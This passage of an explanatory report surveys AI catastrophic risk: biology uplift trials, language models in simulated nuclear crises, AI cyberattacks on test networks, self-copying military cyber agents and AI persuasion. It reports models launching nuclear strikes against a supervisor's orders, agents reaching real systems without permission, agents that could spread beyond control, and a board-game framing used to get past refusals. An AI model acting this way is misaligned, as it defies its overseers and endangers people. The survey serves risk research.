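A modest benefit at each task could add up. If AI multiplied the chance of success by 1.42 at each of three independent tasks, it would nearly triple the chance of completing all three. But the researchers estimate that AI multiplied the chance of completing the core tasks by only 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35, so the trial shows no sign of this compounding. The trial also excluded most of the stages between intention and mass casualties. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks, and did not ask anyone to combine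 the steps, produce large amounts or deliver anything. The 5.2% therefore does not estimate the share of novices who could make a weapon.

Specialists and skilled forecasters had predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would finish. One of the trial's researchers says, in an account published by METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, that the result led several people to lower their risk estimates somewhat. Even a large effect on novices might not raise the danger in proportion. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future trial with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

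The result is also old by the standards of AI. Developers released four frontier models during the trial, and the findings appeared in February 2026, six months after the participants had left the laboratory. Much more capable models have followed. The METR account recommends a new trial about every six months. This one cost $1.9 million, within the range for leading biology benchmarks, but it took four people more than a year, and the account identifies skilled staff as the main shortage.

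### Whether AI can teach laboratory skill

Many biologists doubt that advice, however good, can turn a novice into a weapon maker, because laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge. People acquire this knowledge, such as how to keep a sample sterile or recognise unhealthy cells, through practice and find it hard to put into words. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a report on a small pilot study with ChatGPT, calls skill in carrying out complex procedures one of the main barriers to making biological threats. It criticises earlier studies for testing whether people could describe such work rather than do it.

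The gap between a fourfold gain on the computer and a roughly 1.4-fold gain in the laboratory supports this objection. Participants' ratings in Hong and colleagues' trial also support it. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos show how to perform the physical steps. Over the eight weeks, people who used AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

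One reply is that some tacit knowledge can be put into words. Bengio and colleagues cite a test in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. Models can also suggest what went wrong in a failed experiment from a photograph. In the laboratory trial, however, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, and METR's account suggests that many participants may have been slow to learn how to use the models well. A determined attacker could also spend longer than the trial's eight weeks. But Hong and colleagues found that the participants who used AI most were not clearly more successful at growing cells, so more practice with a chatbot may not be enough.

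The trial also weakens the objection for a reason unrelated to AI. Its designers expected novices to find growing cells difficult without a mentor, but more than half of the internet group managed it. Some laboratory skills may be easier to learn alone than specialists think, at least for undergraduates with a fully equipped laboratory. Nearly everyone still failed at the harder tasks. The need for tacit knowledge therefore looks like a real barrier for novices, though more so for some tasks than others. It does little to stop people who have already spent years in a laboratory.

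### Help for trained scientists

Anthropic uses two thresholds to assess whether a model makes chemical and biological weapons easier to obtain. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a known chemical or biological weapon with catastrophic potential. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it could replace the scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon of that kind.

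In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, which describes the model's testing and risks, Anthropic says it is hard to be fully confident whether the model meets CB-1, but treats it as if it does. Anthropic concludes that Mythos 5 does not cross CB-2, but calls this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for previous models. It says that without safeguards, the model could probably speed up a well-resourced expert team developing a new biological weapon and materially improve the team's chances of success.

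These statements are compatible because the CB-2 threshold concerns whether a model can replace experts. A model that halved the time a team needed but could not replace the team's leading specialist would remain below it. Someone who reads only that Mythos 5 "does not cross" the threshold could easily underestimate how much help Anthropic thinks the model can give.

The trials behind this judgement were small. In one, seven chemists with doctorates used the model to work on a new chemical agent, while three others had only the internet. With three people in the comparison group, one unusually good or poor chemist could hide a real effect or create a false one. Those with the model generally rated its help as moderate and said it had made up for expertise they lacked. The plans looked plausible on paper, but the model could not work out how to make larger quantities or confirm that the physics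 would work. It also made arithmetic mistakes and proposed over-optimistic plans it later had to revise. In a biological trial, five teams each combined a biologist, someone with operational experience and a skilled user of AI.

Mythos 5 also underlies Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic offers to the public with extra safeguards. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with filters that blocked almost all biology queries, partly because skilled attackers can disguise dangerous work as ordinary research. Anthropic cites an American intelligence assessment that several states probably still have offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. The filters would not stop a state that stole the model, and Anthropic thinks a sophisticated state that made a determined attempt would have a significant chance of gaining access to the version without safeguards. It rates the overall catastrophic risk from new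 weapons as low, though higher than for any of its earlier models. In September 2026 Anthropic judged that a successor, Mythos 5.1, also met CB-1 but not CB-2, this time "with some uncertainty".

According to Bengio and colleagues, in 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each released a model with extra safeguards against biological and chemical misuse. OpenAI and Anthropic added them because they could not rule out that their models had crossed the relevant thresholds, though they had no definitive evidence of it. This caution is sensible, but it means that a company's decision to add safeguards is weak evidence that its model helps people make weapons.

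Bengio and colleagues say that controlled studies and new benchmarks suggest AI can give substantially more help with weapons development than the internet alone, but that larger studies are needed to confirm this. Hong and colleagues' larger study, published later, did not confirm substantial help for novices in the laboratory, though it did not test experts.

Nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial of novices using a 2026 model. The closest is a small trial in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from Reflection, an AI developer, in which novices planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus but did no laboratory work. The trial compared an early version of Reflection's Beam model with Kimi K3, an open-weight model that was already available. It covered only one virus, and the results were not statistically significant. Reflection says its laboratory trials are at an early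 stage.

Comparing a new model with an existing one doesn't show how much more either helps attackers than the internet does. If the two models are equally helpful, releasing the new one gives attackers little they don't already have, but both might be much more helpful than a search engine. Small increases can also accumulate unnoticed. If each new model made novices 10% more likely to succeed than the one before, a small trial would almost certainly miss the difference every time, yet after ten releases novices would be about 2.6 times as likely to succeed.

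### Tools that design molecules

Biological and chemical design tools matter here as well as chatbots. These AI models are trained on data about molecules, proteins or genomes, and can propose new ones. In the 2022 demonstration, researchers used such a tool to generate tens of thousands of possible chemical weapons. The tool normally steers drug designers away from toxic molecules, but Bengio and colleagues note that trivial changes were enough to make it generate toxic ones instead.

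The experiment concerned only the knowledge stage. A molecule predicted to be toxic may be harmless, impossible to make in quantity or too unstable to use. An attacker also has to make and deliver more of it to harm more people.

Biological designs can avoid that last limit, because a virus makes copies of itself. Researchers recently used a model trained on biological data to generate a significantly modified virus, which infects bacteria, not people. Bengio and colleagues describe this as the first use of generative AI to design something on the scale of a whole genome. AI-generated designs often fail, so scientists still have to test them, but testing a list of candidates is much faster than inventing each one by hand.

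Many of these tools are easy to obtain. Bengio and colleagues cite a study that rated 23% of the highest-performing biological tools as having high potential for misuse, and found that 61.5% of those were fully open source. So about one in seven of the best tools was both potentially dangerous and free for anyone to copy. Another survey found that only 3% of 375 tools had any safeguards.

Until recently, using such tools well required specialist training. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* explains that AI agents can increasingly run parts of the design process on their own, which opens the tools to more people. It also says that agents let experts test and improve many more designs, and that automated laboratories might eventually carry out the physical experiments. If that happens, trials in which novices handle the equipment themselves will be much less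 useful for judging what an attacker could do.

AI design tools used by experts matter more to the risk of extinction than chatbots used by novices, because they could make the worst possible weapon deadlier. Scientists with good laboratories and time to test their designs, including those in state programmes, are best placed to use the tools this way. Testing would be a serious obstacle even for them, because experiments in cells and animals only imperfectly predict how a new disease would spread among people.

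## Would AI in military and nuclear decisions make wars escalate?

Nuclear weapons already exist, unlike an engineered virus, so AI could make a nuclear catastrophe more likely just by changing how governments behave in a crisis. This could plausibly happen in several ways. Language models that play leaders or advisers in simulated crises often choose nuclear threats, but nobody has measured how much AI changes a real government's decisions.

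### From a border clash to a nuclear launch

*Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke, 2023) distinguishes deliberate escalation, in which a government attacks because it expects to gain, from escalation that neither side intended. Unintended escalation may begin with leaders acting on false information, or with a third party provoking two others into war, for example by hacking one side's command system. Human and machine errors may also combine to launch weapons without a properly informed decision. AI could contribute to all of these.

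If two nuclear-armed rivals patrol a disputed border with armed drones, either government may send a drone where it would not have risked a pilot. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that this makes military action politically easier. Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), in *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*, add that AI might make it harder to tell who carried out an attack, which would make attacking less risky. However, losing a drone rather than a pilot can also make it easier to back down. In June 2019 President Trump called off strikes on Iran because, he said, they were out of proportion to the shooting down of an unmanned drone.

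If one drone fires by mistake and the other side's drones automatically fire back, dozens of drones may be fighting by the time officers learn of it. People still decide what to do next, but they have less time, and the fighting is harder to follow. Clarke and Whittlestone give accidental firing between border patrols as an example of how automation could start or escalate a conflict. Maas and colleagues point out that the AI doesn't have to work well to have this effect. A government may rush its own decision just because it believes its rival can strike within minutes.

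During this crisis, an AI warning system reports that missiles are on their way. How much the leaders should believe it depends on how rare real attacks are:

$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{P(\text{alarm} \mid \text{attack}) \times P(\text{attack})}{P(\text{alarm})}$$

Suppose the chance of a real attack on any day of such a crisis is 1 in 1,000, and the system detects every real attack but also raises a false alarm on 1% of the days without one. Over 1,000 such days, it would give on average one true alarm and about ten false ones, so any particular alarm would have only about a 9% chance of being true. These numbers are invented. The real ones would be hard to determine, because there has never been a large nuclear missile attack on which engineers could test the software.

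A sceptical officer can catch most false alarms. But people who work with automated systems tend to trust the machine over their own judgement, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. An officer who always defers to the software won't catch any of its false alarms. Maas and colleagues warn that even automation meant as a safeguard can increase the overall risk by encouraging this bias or by making the system too complex to understand.

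Leaders are more likely to act on a doubtful alarm if they fear losing their weapons. Nuclear states hide some of their missiles, often in submarines, so they can retaliate after a surprise attack. Maas and colleagues suggest that cheaper and better autonomous naval drones could track those submarines. If a country has four submarines at sea and a rival has a 50% chance of finding each one, independently of the others, the chance of finding all four is about 6%. If the chance of finding each one is 90%, the chance of finding all four is about 66%. So tracking would have to be extremely good before a surprise attack looked safe. But the country with the submarines may not know how good its rival's tracking is, and may be tempted to launch first while it still can. It could also mistake drones sent only to watch its submarines for preparations for an attack.

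AI might also help to prevent wars. Clarke and Whittlestone mention that it could improve translation between governments and help design disarmament agreements. Better analysis of satellite data could also expose a false alarm. The mechanisms above are reasons to worry about particular uses of AI, but they aren't enough to determine whether AI as a whole makes war more or less likely.

### Language models in simulated crises

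Researchers can't experiment with real crises, so they have simulated them with language models. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues gave models control of imaginary countries that could negotiate trade agreements, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. Another model described the consequences of their actions.

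*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that all the models showed statistically significant escalation at the start. Peaceful actions were still more common. Most of the models took violent or nuclear actions, but only rarely. Those models are now several generations old, but the paper reports that a 2025 study of 12 newer models had similar results, and that some of the newer models launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders.

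*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes a more elaborate tournament between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model led one of two nuclear-armed states loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. Every turn, it assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time, and occasionally an accident replaced the chosen action with a more extreme one. The tournament consisted of 21 games and 329 turns in total.

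At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 20 of the 21 games. In 16 games, at least one side went as far as threatening a strategic nuclear attack, the kind that could destroy a country. Each model played 14 times, counting both sides of the game it played against itself:

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons or went further | Threatened a strategic attack or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
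|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 of 14 | 9 of 14 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 of 14 | 5 of 14 | 2, both by accident |

Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and strikes. No model ever chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering, even when it was losing.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when a game had a deadline. In games without one, it was usually restrained and lost all four of its games against other models. In games with a deadline, it used nuclear weapons every time and won six out of eight. Payne can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from the rest of the scenario, because no scenario was run both with and without one. Still, testing only the games without a deadline would have made GPT-5.2 look much safer than it was.

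Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war. Payne writes in some footnotes that GPT-5.2 did too, but he explains in his main text that it chose a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in another, and the accident rule turned both into all-out war. Every nuclear action had a 5% to 15% chance of such an accident. At 10%, the chance of at least one accident in 20 nuclear actions is 88%. The real accident rate is unknown, but if it is above zero, a leader who repeatedly stops just short of total war risks causing it by accident each time.

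The rules also rewarded aggression. The side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. Heavy fighting wore down both sides' forces, but civilian deaths didn't count in deciding the winner. In some scenarios, a leader was also told that the opportunity might not come again. A model playing to win therefore had good reason to escalate, so the high rate of nuclear use is weaker evidence of what the same models would recommend to a government that wanted its people to survive.

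Nobody seems to have repeated Payne's tournament, but two later studies tested related questions. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) asked nine models to make a single decision at the end of a fictional conflict. The models advised a country that could destroy its opponent with no possibility of retaliation, and whose leaders expected to win. Five of the nine launched in most runs, regardless of the language or how badly the country was losing.

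Claude Sonnet 4.6 was more hesitant, and its launch rate depended heavily on the language used. When its country was already winning easily, it launched in 40% of 30 runs in English and in none of 30 in Japanese. In a separate test, Touchent told the model to write out all its reasoning in English, and the launch rate rose to 93%. It was 37% when the same English prompt told the model to reason in Japanese. Nobody could retaliate in these scenarios, so the results are weak evidence about deterrence, but they show that a detail with no military significance can greatly change how often a model launches.

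*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on a much larger scale. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers varied the country that needed advice and some of the wording, and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models could recommend doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear weapons.

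Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of its answers on escalation, and Claude never did. Nuclear threats were much more common. The share of answers recommending either a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM. It also varied by country, averaging 31% for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Some of that difference may reflect real military doctrines rather than bias.

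The models often gave different answers when asked the same question again. All five answers matched for only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24%, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked such a question only once couldn't tell that the next answer might be different.

Nuclear weapons were used in 95% of Payne's games but in under 2% of the answers in Jensen and colleagues' study, partly because the first figure counts whole games and the second counts single decisions. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, or about 32 decisions across the two sides. If each decision independently had a 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, about 48% of games would include at least one. The rest of the gap probably comes from the different models and from Payne's rules, which had each model try to win against an opponent that kept escalating.

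### What a game can show about a government

These experiments are good evidence that a language model's military advice can depend on the wording, the deadline, the language or chance. That matters even if no government lets a model give orders, because a model's summary or list of options can influence the person who gives them. The experiments are also useful for comparing models and finding situations in which a normally cautious one becomes aggressive.

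These simulations are much weaker evidence about what governments would do. A president has advisers who disagree, allies who object and a telephone line to the other side. Payne suggests that fear helped to restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962, and that models may lack it. He also suggests that human restraint may be more fragile than it looks, because the world has had nuclear weapons for only about 80 years and historians can study only crises that ended without nuclear war.

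Researchers can only show that models are more aggressive than people if people play the same game. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues had human players. Lamparth and colleagues compared the two in 2024, using a war game between the United States and China without nuclear options. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, the models could be more aggressive than national security experts, and the models' responses changed with the scenario.

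Touchent found that several models refused to answer when asked directly about using nuclear weapons, so he presented the decision as a move in a board game. The models may have treated it as only a game, so their launching in the game is not a reliable guide to how they would respond to a real request. The result is still a concern, because someone could use the same framing to get an answer from a model that would otherwise refuse.

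A better experiment would randomly give some teams of officers an AI adviser and others only human staff, then put them all through the same crisis. Comparing their decisions would show the AI's effect, including whether officers trusted it too much. Jensen and colleagues recommend studying people and models together, and testing the exact systems governments intend to use, because different instructions or documents can change what a model recommends.

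### Could armed swarms kill on a massive scale?

Autonomous weapons might also kill enormous numbers of people without setting off a nuclear war. Zachary Kallenborn, who co-wrote the study of existential terrorism, argued in 2020 that swarms of armed drones could count as weapons of mass destruction. Maas and colleagues quote his view that a swarm could cause as much death and destruction as the Hiroshima and Nagasaki bombs, though not as much as most other major nuclear weapons. Those bombs killed at least 140,000 people in Hiroshima and 74,000 in Nagasaki. Some campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons make a similar argument, but UN diplomats have mostly debated whether such weapons could comply with the laws of war.

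A weapon can fit that label and still be far from causing a global catastrophe, which Maas and colleagues define as at least a million deaths across several regions of the world. They examine an estimate by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, who thinks a small killer drone could cost as little as $100. If half the drones succeeded, an attack with 100,000 casualties would take 200,000 drones. The drones would cost $20 million and delivering them would cost another $20 million, for a total of $40 million.

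On the same assumptions, killing a million people would take two million drones and $400 million. Maas and colleagues doubt that anyone could obtain enough suitable drones within about a decade, citing a 2019 forecast that the world's armed forces would buy only about 2,000 attack drones over the following ten years. But consumers bought around five million drones in 2020, and both figures predate Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so production now looks like a weaker obstacle. The attackers would still need to arm the drones, get them within range of their victims and overcome any defences. A terrorist group would also struggle to hide preparations on this scale.

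States with nuclear weapons have little reason to use swarms for mass killing. A Minuteman III missile with three warheads costs about $48.5 million, only slightly more than Aguirre's swarm, and a single modern warhead could kill hundreds of thousands of people. The American war plan of 1962 would have killed an estimated 285 million people in the target countries alone. Swarms would be more attractive to a government that cannot get nuclear weapons, or to one that wants to kill a particular group and leave cities intact. Maas and colleagues say the use of swarms for genocide, or to deliver chemical or biological weapons, needs more research.

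Killing all eight billion people would take 16 billion drones at Aguirre's success rate, which is 3,200 times the number that consumers bought in 2020, and the drones would have to find everyone who hid. Clarke and Whittlestone find it "hard to tell a plausible story" in which autonomous weapons directly cause a global catastrophe, though this is a brief judgement in a footnote, with no calculation to support it. They do think the spread of such weapons would indirectly make a catastrophe more likely, and that regulating them successfully would be good practice for regulating more advanced AI.

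Maas and colleagues also consider the combination of AI and nuclear weapons a far more likely source of global catastrophe than drone swarms. A drone that starts a fight between nuclear powers could therefore be more dangerous than a million drones aimed at a city.

### What nuclear powers have promised

In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi jointly affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states had said something similar by August 2026: the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan. The other two are Israel, which has never officially confirmed having nuclear weapons, and North Korea.

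These statements are useful, and they fit what is publicly known about military plans. Maas and colleagues found that few states seemed interested in fully automating nuclear command, although some American commentators had called for an automated system of retaliation. Building one is strategically tempting. Payne cites research suggesting that a nuclear threat may be more believable if an automated system backs it, because the leaders who made the threat would find it harder to change their minds.

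But a promise about the final decision leaves out almost everything that leads up to it. A leader who personally orders a launch is in control in one sense, even if software detected the supposed attack, estimated how many minutes were left and chose the targets. The promises also don't cover the AI in border drones or in the ships that follow nuclear submarines, either of which could start a crisis.

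"Human control" can also mean very little. In the late Cold War, the Soviet Union built Perimeter, or "Dead Hand". Once someone had switched it on during a crisis, it could launch the country's missiles semi-automatically if its sensors detected a nuclear attack and it lost contact with the Kremlin. A few human operators remained part of the system, so a government might have described even Perimeter as under human control.

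Other countries would find such promises hard to check. Satellites can photograph missile silos, but they can't show how much an officer relies on a computer. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* adds that there is currently no way to verify whether an advanced model would make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. Governments could still make more specific promises, such as never treating a warning from AI as confirmed until people have checked it against a separate source, or keeping autonomous weapons away from one another's nuclear forces. The second of these would be easier to check, because rivals could observe whether a drone was following a submarine.

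## Can AI-driven cyberattacks and persuasion destabilise whole societies?

A society can break down without a mass-casualty weapon. Attackers might cut off its electricity, water and payments, or turn its people against their government and one another. AI models can now break into well-secured test networks on their own, and in text conversations they persuade people more effectively than champion debaters do. There is much less evidence that either ability could bring down a whole country.

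### Breaking into test networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how well AI models carry out cyberattacks on simulated networks. One simulation, The Last Ones, represents a small company's network and takes 32 steps to complete. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*.

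A later version of the model finished 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* It also finished 3 of 10 attempts at Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes Cooling Tower as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, the kind that runs pumps and turbines, so it is more relevant to power cuts than an attack on an office network would be. But both networks were small and undefended, and the models started with access that a real attacker would first have to gain.

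AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a better-secured network with no deliberately planted way in. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the slightly older GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every run it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

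AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no human defenders were watching the network. A set-up error also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-secured organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. But according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, he notes that Zero Energy may be more secure than many real company networks. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI regards the results as a minimum because the models may be capable of more than the test revealed.

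The test's lack of defenders matters less as attacks get faster. Suppose a security team has a 10% chance of noticing an intruder each hour. An attack that lasts 42.6 hours would have about a 1% chance of going unnoticed, one that lasts 15.4 hours would have about a 20% chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, at just over five hours, would have had about a 57% chance. A real intruder might also slow down to avoid attention, which the test did not reward.

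Other people may soon have similar tools. AISI found that the open-weight models it tested in 2026 were four to seven months behind the best closed models at cyberattacks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. If that gap holds, then during 2027 anyone could download a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra and remove its safeguards.

### Attacks on real targets

The documented campaigns have mostly involved theft and spying. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to CyberScoop, these included a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations.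 Reuters reports that AI did much of the work in these campaigns, often with people overseeing it.

Anthropic says AI has removed the skill advantage that state hackers once had over lone criminals. In a separate analysis of 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse, Anthropic found that the most dangerous users stood out for how they orchestrated the AI's work rather than for their technical skill. This supports the argument that AI gives more people the means to attack. But Anthropic can see only the misuse it detects on its own models. Spying on 20 organisations also doesn't show that attackers could disable them.

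An attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions in November 2026 came closer to disrupting everyday life. The department shut down its online benefits and pensions services as a precaution. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told Parliament that AI had enabled the attack but did not describe how (Martin, *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*, 2026). The government said pensions and benefits were still being paid. Bureau of AI's *UK DWP hack that locked benefits claimants out of online services* (2026), a weaker source, says some claimants reported missed or late payments and that 600 civil servants moved to the phone lines.

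The NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*. Some caused downtime, but they exploited old weaknesses and did nothing that ordinary attackers couldn't do. AI made them faster, cheaper and more persistent. ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had* says the agency received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks in the year to August 2026 and considered 80 of them nationally significant. Ransomware locks up a victim's data until the victim pays, and the agency thinks a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure using AI-powered malware is "highly likely" by 2028, according to The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*.

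More capable attackers won't necessarily want to cause more destruction. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) says AI is unlikely to change hostile actors' goals fundamentally. A spy wants to remain undetected, and a ransomware gang needs a victim that can still pay. Such attackers may cause a lot of damage, but they have little to gain from the collapse of the country they target. But AI agents can go beyond what their users want, and in 2026 some agents reached real organisations' systems without permission during tests.

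### Military agents that copy themselves

Governments have stronger reasons to threaten whole societies. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) argues that states will build AI agents that plan and carry out cyberattacks without human help. A state that wants to deter its enemies can threaten their electricity, fuel and water. It could also build a "cyber dead hand", which would retaliate automatically if an attack killed its leaders or cut the country off from the internet. Dubber and Lazar think this would appeal especially to smaller countries that can't afford nuclear weapons. Fear of falling behind could lead governments to deploy these agents before testing them properly.

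They also argue that such an agent would be hard to stop. A rogue drone eventually runs out of fuel and ammunition, but a software agent could spread copies or parts of itself across computers in many countries and rebuild whatever defenders removed. Dubber and Lazar mainly fear losing control of such an agent, but a government could also release one deliberately. In either case, they think removing it completely might require rebuilding large parts of the world's telecommunications networks.

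Dubber and Lazar found no public evidence that anyone had deployed such an agent. In 2025 they thought AI was weakest at deciding autonomously how to achieve the attacker's final aim, although AI tools already existed for the earlier stages. AISI's results since then suggest AI has become considerably better at this. But an agent that runs on scattered computers would have to work over slow and unreliable connections, and at least some of its parts would need powerful chips, which limits where it could hide. Dubber and Lazar call these engineering problems and expect well-funded states to solve them within a few years.

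They also answer three objections:

- Autonomous agents may be too fragile to work unsupervised. They reply that computers communicate in standard formats, which are easier for software to interpret than a battlefield. Two much simpler programs, WannaCry and NotPetya, spread around the world in 2017 and caused over $14 billion in damage.
- Defenders might notice a large model copying itself. They reply that several past intruders moved hundreds of gigabytes without anyone detecting them in time.
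- States could agree to a ban. They reply that inspectors would struggle to verify it, because revealing a cyberweapon exposes the flaw it exploits, and that stolen code spreads much more easily than uranium.

The third reply is convincing, but the example in the first also counts against Dubber and Lazar. The damage from WannaCry and NotPetya was less than 0.02% of the world's economic output that year, and no society broke down. An agent that adapts could do far more harm, but how much more is in dispute. Dubber and Lazar don't estimate how long the power would stay off or how many people would die. Their definition of catastrophic risk also starts at around the scale of the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, which killed about 230,000 people, well below the several million deaths that Chin requires.

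### What limits the damage

A country's power stations, waterworks and banks use different equipment and software, so an attack that works on one may fail on another. AI weakens this protection because it can adapt an attack to each target. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, attempts on 10,000 different networks would cost about $1.7 million. But that figure covers only the computing, and an attacker who controls a power station's office network does not necessarily control its turbines.

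Staff can also run some equipment by hand. Dubber and Lazar recommend manual controls, paper copies of critical records, and barriers between networks that stop an intruder in a water system from reaching the power grid. They warn that many operators lack these defences, partly because of the cost.

How much stays out of action depends on repairs as well as attacks. If attackers disable facilities at a steady rate, the average number out of action is:

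$$\text{Facilities down} = \text{facilities disabled per day} \times \text{days needed to restore each}$$

If attackers disabled two of a country's 100 power stations each day, and engineers needed three days to restore each one, about six would be down at any time. If each repair took 30 days, the number would climb to about 60, and the country would face a severe shortage of electricity. Restoring deleted software from a backup may take days, but replacing a ruined generator can take months, so an attack that physically damages equipment is much more dangerous than one that only wipes computers.

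Defenders can also use AI to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them. But the energy industry still relies on old systems that weren't designed to go online and that operators often can't update. The NCSC advises organisations to fix flaws within hours, disconnect systems they can't protect, and practise recovering from an attack. Haigh admits that none of this advice is new, which suggests that the main problem is getting organisations to follow it.

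AISI's tests end when a model has taken over a simulated network. They provide no evidence about the later steps towards social breakdown, in which outages spread, outlast people's supplies of food and clean water, and leave the government unable to keep order. The evidence supports a serious risk of disruption, but it can't support a confident prediction of collapse until someone can estimate how likely those later steps are.

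### How persuasive AI is

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as targets of persuasion. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

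The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who helped choose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. There were also 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. AI beat every group:

| Human persuaders | Points they moved opinion, compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
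| Winners of an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them reduced its lead but did not remove it. The lead disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' message length and writing speed. These limits cut the number of checkable claims it made per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants mostly could not tell them apart. So someone may lose little persuasive power by spreading falsehoods.

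The fourth experiment tested behaviour by letting participants donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation with an AI or a canvasser. Compared with the control group, AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and canvassers by about 7 pence. But giving away a few pence is much easier than changing one's vote, and very different from joining a riot.

Most of the effect on opinions also faded. Among participants who replied to a follow-up five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither was any effect on donations.

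### From changed minds to disorder

The median conversation in the opinion experiments lasted 14 minutes, and most political messages get much less attention than that. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants, and they acknowledge that such long conversations would be hard to reproduce elsewhere. They also cite 59 randomised experiments on political advertising, in which the effects were small whatever the message, sender or audience. They argue that a campaign's reach can matter more than how persuasive each message is.

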